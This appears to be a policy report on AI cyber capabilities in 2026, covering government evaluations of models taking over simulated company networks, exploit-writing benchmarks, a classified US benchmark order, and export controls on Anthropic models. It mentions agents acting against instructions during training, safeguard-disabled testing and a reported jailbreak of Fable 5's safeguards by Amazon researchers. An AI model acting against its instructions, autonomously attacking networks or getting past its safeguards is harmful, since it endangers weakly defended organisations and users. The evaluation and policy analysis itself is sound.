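The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview and published its results that spring in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level isolated challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025.

The more important result came from a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when the budget ran out, so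 an attacker with a larger token budget might get further.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure doesn't show whether it could attack industrial machinery.

AISI said that its test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms. The tests also started after an attacker had gained access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This is a narrower claim than the phrase "full network takeover" might suggest, but it is still serious because many small firms, schools and clinics have weak defences.

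Some weeks later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. So a published result can go out of date without a company announcing a new model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes GPT-5.5 as only the second model to complete The Last Ones.

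AISI also tracks the length of the tasks models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend. It is unclear by exactly how much, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

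By the end of the year AISI had built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models took over the range in every run they completed.

| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
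| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also notes that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. So even in December, the public tests did not show how a frontier model fares against people trying to stop it.

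### Which threshold?

Cheng and colleagues cite the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for restricting it. Whether the model had crossed a threshold is a separate question, and the answer depends on whose threshold one uses.

OpenAI's "Critical" level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. It also covers models that, given only a broad goal, can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's exploits of operating systems and browsers come close to the first description. But most of those exploits were secret in April, and Anthropic's staff had worked with the model to make some of the browser attacks more severe. AISI's results don't establish that the model meets the second description, because AISI's targets were not hardened.

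One benchmark suggests that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted, might not have met OpenAI's definition of Critical. CyScenarioBench, built by the security company Irregular, tests whether models can carry out an attack from beginning to end. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI placed one level below Critical, and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. A single benchmark can't settle the matter, especially as Mythos Preview's greatest strength was writing exploits.

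### How officials reacted

The British government's public response was measured. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, says that governments felt they needed independent verification. AISI could supply it because it had run the same kinds of test on models since 2023. AISI gave organisations the conventional advice to install updates promptly, control access, configure systems securely and keep good logs. By December the tone was more urgent. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

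Anthropic said in April that it was in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about Mythos Preview's uses in attack and defence. It did not name the officials or report what they had told it. The White House showed its concern more clearly in June, when it issued Executive Order 14409, which covers only cyber abilities. That fits the view that Mythos Preview prompted the order, though the timing doesn't prove it.

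The Associated Press later reported that an official said Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. If this is true, the government had direct evidence of the danger that no outsider could examine. But the partner programme was meant for finding flaws in one's own systems, so the discovery is less alarming than it may sound. The statement also doesn't show how serious the flaws were or whether an intruder could have reached them.

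It is also unclear how much say officials had over who else could use the model. In May, Anthropic said it would work with the US and allied governments to bring in more partners, but it did not say whether those governments could veto a partner or whether any official had objected to wider access. If an official did object in private, the public might see only a slower expansion, which would look the same as caution by the company.

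### Was the danger new?

Some independent observers accepted Anthropic's case, including the developer Simon Willison, who wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). Others thought the alarm excessive. The academic Mohammad Ahmad took a middle position in WVU ENews' *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat but it doesn’t rewrite the rules* (2026).

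*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) is the most careful public review. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also found that people had thought the two models were equal partly because some of the early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

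The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were spending far more on the search, partly with Anthropic's money, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code, so AISLE's claim weakens Anthropic's but doesn't refute it.

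The results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, are better evidence for the sceptics. Its maintainers had already run several AI tools over the code. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

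Epoch AI seems right to conclude that the advance in exploit writing was large and clear, while the advance in discovery may have been modest. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also need exploits. So if cheaper public models could already find most of the flaws, keeping Mythos Preview private hindered defenders less than attackers.

Sceptics also observed that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5. This is fairly weak evidence, because GPT-5.5 was considerably worse at writing exploits than the finished Mythos Preview, and victims often discover an intrusion long after it happens.

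The restriction could only delay wide access to these capabilities. Anthropic expected defenders to benefit most from such models in the end, but feared that attackers might gain in the meantime. In May it forecast that models of this level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, which was about right. Anthropic released a slightly stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a Chinese model whose weights became public in November matched it on three new ranges. Defenders therefore had about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model.

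They could not make full use of that time. By May 22 Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed longer to write fixes. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. More money for maintainers might have reduced the danger at least as much as restricting the model for longer.

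### Why details of unpatched flaws stay secret

If the details of an unpatched flaw become public, ordinary users can do little to protect themselves until a fix exists. The long-standing practice in the software industry is for whoever finds a flaw to tell the maintainer privately, then publish the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first.

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone slow to install it is exposed, and models like Mythos Preview make that delay more dangerous. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

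Anthropic also gave outsiders a partial way to hold it to account in the meantime. For some of the secret flaws and exploits, it published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document by a standard formula. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that exact text in April. Until then the hash proves almost nothing about the contents, and Anthropic acknowledged that the files could be empty. It promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For anything it had reported by April 7, that deadline fell no later than August 20.

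A government could use the same method by publishing the hash of a test report when it restricts a model, then releasing the report once the flaws it describes have been patched. It could still publish other information in the meantime. While most of the serious flaws Mythos Preview had found were still secret, Anthropic and AISI between them published the number of those flaws, the model's scores and the kinds of tests they ran.

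## The June 2026 executive order and its classified benchmark

On June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to invite developers to submit the most capable ones for review. The order does not mention CAISI. News reports have often got one of its main provisions slightly wrong.

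### How the order came about

The administration had spent its first year moving away from AI oversight. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts that on his first day back in office Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order, which had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models. Weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety". By early May 2026 the White House was turning towards oversight, and the leading AI companies wanted to work with it to get tools to defenders faster.

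An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model. The White House dropped that draft on May 21, and the order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days. That is long enough for most of the public cyber tests, in which a model may attack a simulated network for a few hours, but it would be too short for a study like the eight-week laboratory trial of AI help in biology.

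### What section 3 asks for

Section 3 of the order deals with new models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, until August 1 to complete two tasks. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at advanced hacking, and to determine the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Section 3(b) requires them to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

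The test covers only cyber ability, so a model that gave excellent advice on making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would never become a covered frontier model. General improvements in a model tend to improve its hacking too, as they did with Mythos Preview, so most of the strongest models may cross the threshold anyway. But the classified process would still measure only their hacking, so its results would not show whether they pose a biological risk.

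The order is less clear about who decides what. After describing the process, the threshold and the sharing of results, section 3(a) continues: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". This most naturally means that the director sets the threshold, since that is the only thing the subsection tells anyone to "determine". Ropes & Gray, a law firm, describes the NSA as a gatekeeper, which suggests that the agency also decides which models cross the threshold. Senator Ted Budd (2026) reads the sentence as letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Section 3(b) leaves the decision about a particular model to "the Federal Government". The NSA may well end up doing all of this, but the order does not clearly settle whose view would prevail if agencies disagreed about a model.

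Section 2 gave CISA until July 2 to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models, where appropriate, even though the agencies had until August 1 to decide what a covered frontier model was.

### Thirty days before what?

Under the executive order, developers may give the government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days", ending when they plan "to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service describes this window correctly and gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. Many reports, including Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, instead say that the government gets access for up to 30 days before a model's public release.

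The difference could be months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first outside partners on April 7. If the order had been in force, the government's window could have opened on March 8 and would have closed when those partners got the model. Under the wording in the press, there would have been no release date to count back from, because Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public.

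The word "other" also implies that the government is a trusted partner and the first to get the model. The order provides for no further review after the remaining partners get the model and before the public does. It also doesn't explain how to count the days if a developer skips the partner stage.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still take part. The order does not require the government to reach a verdict by the end of the period, and it does not specify what happens if testers find something alarming.

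### What the text classifies

The word "classified" appears once in the order, where it describes the benchmarking process. The rest of the scheme has looser secrecy rules, or none.

| Part of the scheme | What the text provides |
|---|---|
| Benchmarking process | Classified |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Comes out of the classified process, with no separate rule on secrecy |
| Assessments of models | Officials share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
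| Government access to a model | Confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms |
| Voluntary framework | No rule on secrecy |
| Names of covered models and trusted partners | No rule on secrecy |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | No rule on secrecy |

Without amending the order, officials could therefore name the covered models, describe in general terms what the threshold means, or explain how they choose trusted partners. They could also release the framework, which they completed on time, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Withholding this information is a separate decision from classifying the test and needs its own reasons.

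### How voluntary the scheme is

Section 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

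Critics object to the scheme on different but compatible grounds. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) credits the order with creating the basis for a workable system but faults it for not making the system mandatory. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the scheme rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A company can decline to take part, but one that takes part has few protections, because section 5 also says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

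Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry joins. A company that stays out may then face informal pressure or damage to its reputation.

### GOLD EAGLE

Section 2(d) orders a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House launched it as GOLD EAGLE on July 14, twelve days after the order's deadline. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon are setting it up in voluntary collaboration with industry.

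The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches. If three banks and a cloud company all use AI to scan the same open-source software, its maintainer, perhaps a volunteer, might receive four reports of one flaw and a dozen false alarms. A clearinghouse could have one organisation do the scan, check the result and pass on a single report. That would help with the kind of backlog Mythos Preview created in the spring.

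The public knows GOLD EAGLE's purpose, the departments involved and the kinds of participants. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* lists the participants as government agencies, critical infrastructure companies and open-source software partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury was working with the private sector to protect financial institutions and "close vulnerabilities", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). At the launch, the White House said the clearinghouse was already receiving vulnerability reports and prioritising patches, CyberScoop reported. Two weeks later, Mayer Brown (2026) still considered key questions about the initiative unanswered.

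Judging whether the clearinghouse works would require simple totals, such as how many flaws participants have reported and how many they have fixed. Anthropic gave such totals for its own programme after about six weeks, without describing the unpatched flaws. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers. It also notes that the order provides no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

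The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that someone suing a company might later subpoena what the company told the clearinghouse. It advises participants to check that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects them.

The order gives CISA a role in the clearinghouse, the benchmark and the framework, but that role has become less certain. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that a new White House group on AI did not include the agency. Experts said that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

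### What CAISI's reports contain

CAISI's published evaluations show some of what a government can disclose about a model. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST also warned that censorship and weak security in the models might put users and national security at risk. The tone partly reflected a trade rivalry, and NIST noted that DeepSeek was helping to drive a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide.

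The next DeepSeek report, of May 1, 2026, gives more of the working. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It chose the benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It ran the model on rented cloud processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends, then checked its setup by reproducing one of the company's own published scores. Six of the nine results show the pattern:

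| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

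DeepSeek's figures suggested that its model was level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI put the lag at about eight months. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests, as the table shows. DeepSeek's model nearly matched the American models on well-known public tests, but it fell well behind on the hacking challenges and on the PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 questions, which are not public and so are less likely to have been in its training data.

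To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task has an even chance. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then converts ability into a score on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On a task where DeepSeek had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance.

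CAISI also disclosed weaknesses in its evaluation. It ran only some of the hacking challenges on DeepSeek and estimated the 32% figure from those. It also capped how much text a model could process on these challenges, so the scores might understate what a patient attacker could achieve. The eight-month figure combines five fields, so it is a poor guide to any single danger.

CAISI did not publish PortBench's questions, so outsiders can't repeat that test. They can still see what it measures, how each model scored, and how much it affects the conclusion. The hacking benchmark is public, and anyone with enough computing power can run it.

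### The reported order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause would last while officials implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story.

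Axios reported a similar episode from earlier. A person familiar with the matter said that CAISI had announced new testing agreements and was then told to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its order. NIST's list of CAISI announcements has no entries between the DeepSeek report in May and a report in July, which is consistent with that account. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer Axios' questions about why CAISI had no role in the order.

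Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two senior White House officials on June 26. He asked them to let CAISI keep working with other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued mostly on grounds of competition, writing that published tests help American researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and supported the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure, so the letter is hard to read as opposition to the order.

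If there was a pause, it was short or had exceptions. CAISI finished a 21-page assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). On July 23, CAISI and the UK's AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. CAISI followed with a report on GLM-5.3 on September 17, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis of the same model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

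The first of these reports, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also scores American models for comparison, including Mythos Preview with its outer safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, which tests writing attacks for known browser flaws, Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available points, GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%, Opus 4.8 earned 38.1% and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%. On the hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 came first with 70.5%, and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%. A US agency therefore published scores for the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict its model about five weeks after the reported halt.

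The report also assesses safeguards separately from ability. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers tried well-known jailbreaks. But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks, which had no malicious wording. Testing only openly malicious requests would have made the safeguards look much stronger than they were.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was useful because it came out a week after the model's launch and four days before the planned deadline for releasing its weights. Kimi K3 took over AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice on a target, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. The agencies acknowledged that they had run only a selection of tests and had based their overall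 estimate of the model's cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

The evaluations of named models that CAISI has published under that name, including its November 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, have been about Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. There are innocent reasons for this. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission, whereas CAISI sees unreleased American models under agreements that don't provide for publication. But this also suits the administration, because the public mostly sees reports in which American companies are ahead. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing, which is easier to reconcile with these releases if the report referred to work on American models, or to a stop that began after the summer.

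CAISI's formal duties have not shrunk. NIST still assigns it the unclassified evaluations, including those on biological and chemical weapons, and assessments of both American and foreign systems. Its new name, CAISSI, follows an executive order that replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" across the government. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes that change from inside NASA.

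It has also begun to publish with the NSA. In October the two agencies and CISA issued NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide for companies whose AI agents act against instructions during training or testing. Its ten voluntary practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guide shows that the NSA can work openly with a civilian agency, at least on advice to companies.

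### Should an intelligence agency run the tests?

There is a good case for the NSA. It has some of the government's best hackers, while CAISI is a small unit. Public tests mostly use undefended simulated networks, and the NSA should know much more about how real defences work and how foreign attackers get past them. It could also test a model on secret flaws, which could not have leaked into the model's training data. The DeepSeek results suggest this matters, since the model did much better on familiar public tests.

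Biden's 2024 memorandum also assigned the classified cyber tests to the NSA, so the arrangement is not entirely new. Under the 2026 order, however, the classified test determines a model's official status, and the civilian unit has no stated role in it.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that AI companies have good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". He concluded that the government needs to be able to evaluate models itself. His argument supports testing by any government agency.

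The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It gathers foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computers, and a model that finds unknown flaws would help it do that. Early access could give it weeks to search for flaws before the companies that need to fix them have the model. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model but leaves officials and developers to work them out. A published rule requiring the NSA to report any flaws it finds during a review would largely address this concern.

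Ropes & Gray also notes that nobody outside government can comment on the classified criteria as they could on an ordinary federal standard. It adds that foreign developers may be unwilling to hand an unreleased model to an American spy agency, or their governments may object. That would leave out many open-weight models, which no one can recall after release.

CAISI's July reports give different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, 21.4% in one and 24% in the other. A change in the setup might explain the gap, which doesn't alter the ranking, but any reader can notice it and ask about it. If a similar discrepancy in the classified benchmark decided whether a model was covered, only people with clearance could spot it, and the Federation of American Scientists fears that nobody would catch such mistakes.

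On balance, the NSA's expertise is a strong reason to have it write and run the hardest cyber tests, but there is much less reason for that expertise to keep the results within government. CAISI has kept its PortBench questions secret while publishing every model's score. The NSA could do the same with a classified benchmark, and section 3(a) already lets officials share assessments with researchers.

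## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that set up only voluntary reviews of AI models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes this as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce explained very little in public, and most of what outsiders know comes from letters that reporters obtained and from Anthropic's account.

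### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping the company attack Fable's safeguards before launch. It says nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a single unnamed person close to Anthropic also claimed that the government had approved the release.

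Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. Rasser recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the order came after a 24-hour scramble. Amazon had mixed interests, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power but also competes with it.

Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The letter required a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.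 The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to do so.

Americans lost access because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut them off. Anyone familiar with such services could have predicted the loss of access, but no public evidence shows whether Lutnick intended it.

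Anthropic announced the order that night, and a US official confirmed the next day that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Reuters saw a copy on June 15. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but gave no facts to show that these models posed it. The first reports of the text therefore seemed to conflict, though both were fair. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic said it had received the evidence of a jailbreak only verbally.

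### Exemption, withdrawal and return

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials at the Commerce Department and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order (US House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind it and asked whether other public models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

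On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the letter, and Bloomberg and Axios also saw the text. Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an "Annex A", for those organisations' foreign employees and for Anthropic's. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier in the month. Many of them, apparently including all the foreign ones, therefore remained cut off.

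The names in the annex and the method officials used to choose them are not public. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The controls on Fable 5 did not change.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he announced this himself on X. According to Spencer Fane, the letter lifting the controls recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose a licence "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

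The detailed terms of those commitments remain undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach. The letter included no criteria for bringing the controls back and no provision for giving Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The day before, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more American and foreign partners, although it no longer needed a licence to do so. Officials therefore seem to have kept some say over who got the model after their legal control ended.

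### Applying export law to a hosted model

Commerce has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce does not publish these letters, but it often follows them with public rules. The June letter took a familiar form, but its breadth was new because it covered every foreigner, while such letters typically concern certain customers.

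Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

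That list of countries includes China and Russia but not Canada or Britain. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using that risk to restrict every foreign person. Because the letter did not restrict Americans, a Russian agent could still pose as one online. That would weaken any argument from Commerce that Canadians had to be restricted because an agent could pose as one.

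The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process they believe the section requires.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because is-informed letters do not need approval from the other departments that review licence applications. If the House members read the statute correctly, his explanation fits the regulation better than it fits the statute.

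A more basic difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. A user in Toronto sends text and gets text back, but the weights stay on the company's servers. The bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on those opinions and that the opinions were still on the bureau's website after the June order.

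The rule on deemed exports has a similar limit. It applies to a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review points out that the bureau explained in its 2016 rule revision that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

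In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access. Its supporters would have had little reason to pass it if they thought Commerce already had that power.

Commerce could reply in two ways. It could point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the exclusion of object code suggests that the possibility of slow, partial copying does not count as a release.

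The more promising reply is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include tools for cyberattack. A working attack that Fable 5 wrote for a foreign user could arguably qualify, but a summary of a lease would not. To justify banning both, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate them, which was the point in dispute.

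Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible, but he wrote that on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The published text made the argument based on outputs harder, because Lutnick had applied the requirement to the models and had not identified any dangerous class of answers. A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend. It would have affected only the foreign staff at Anthropic who work with the weights, though the company might have needed some of them to fix the problem.

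### The Legion suit

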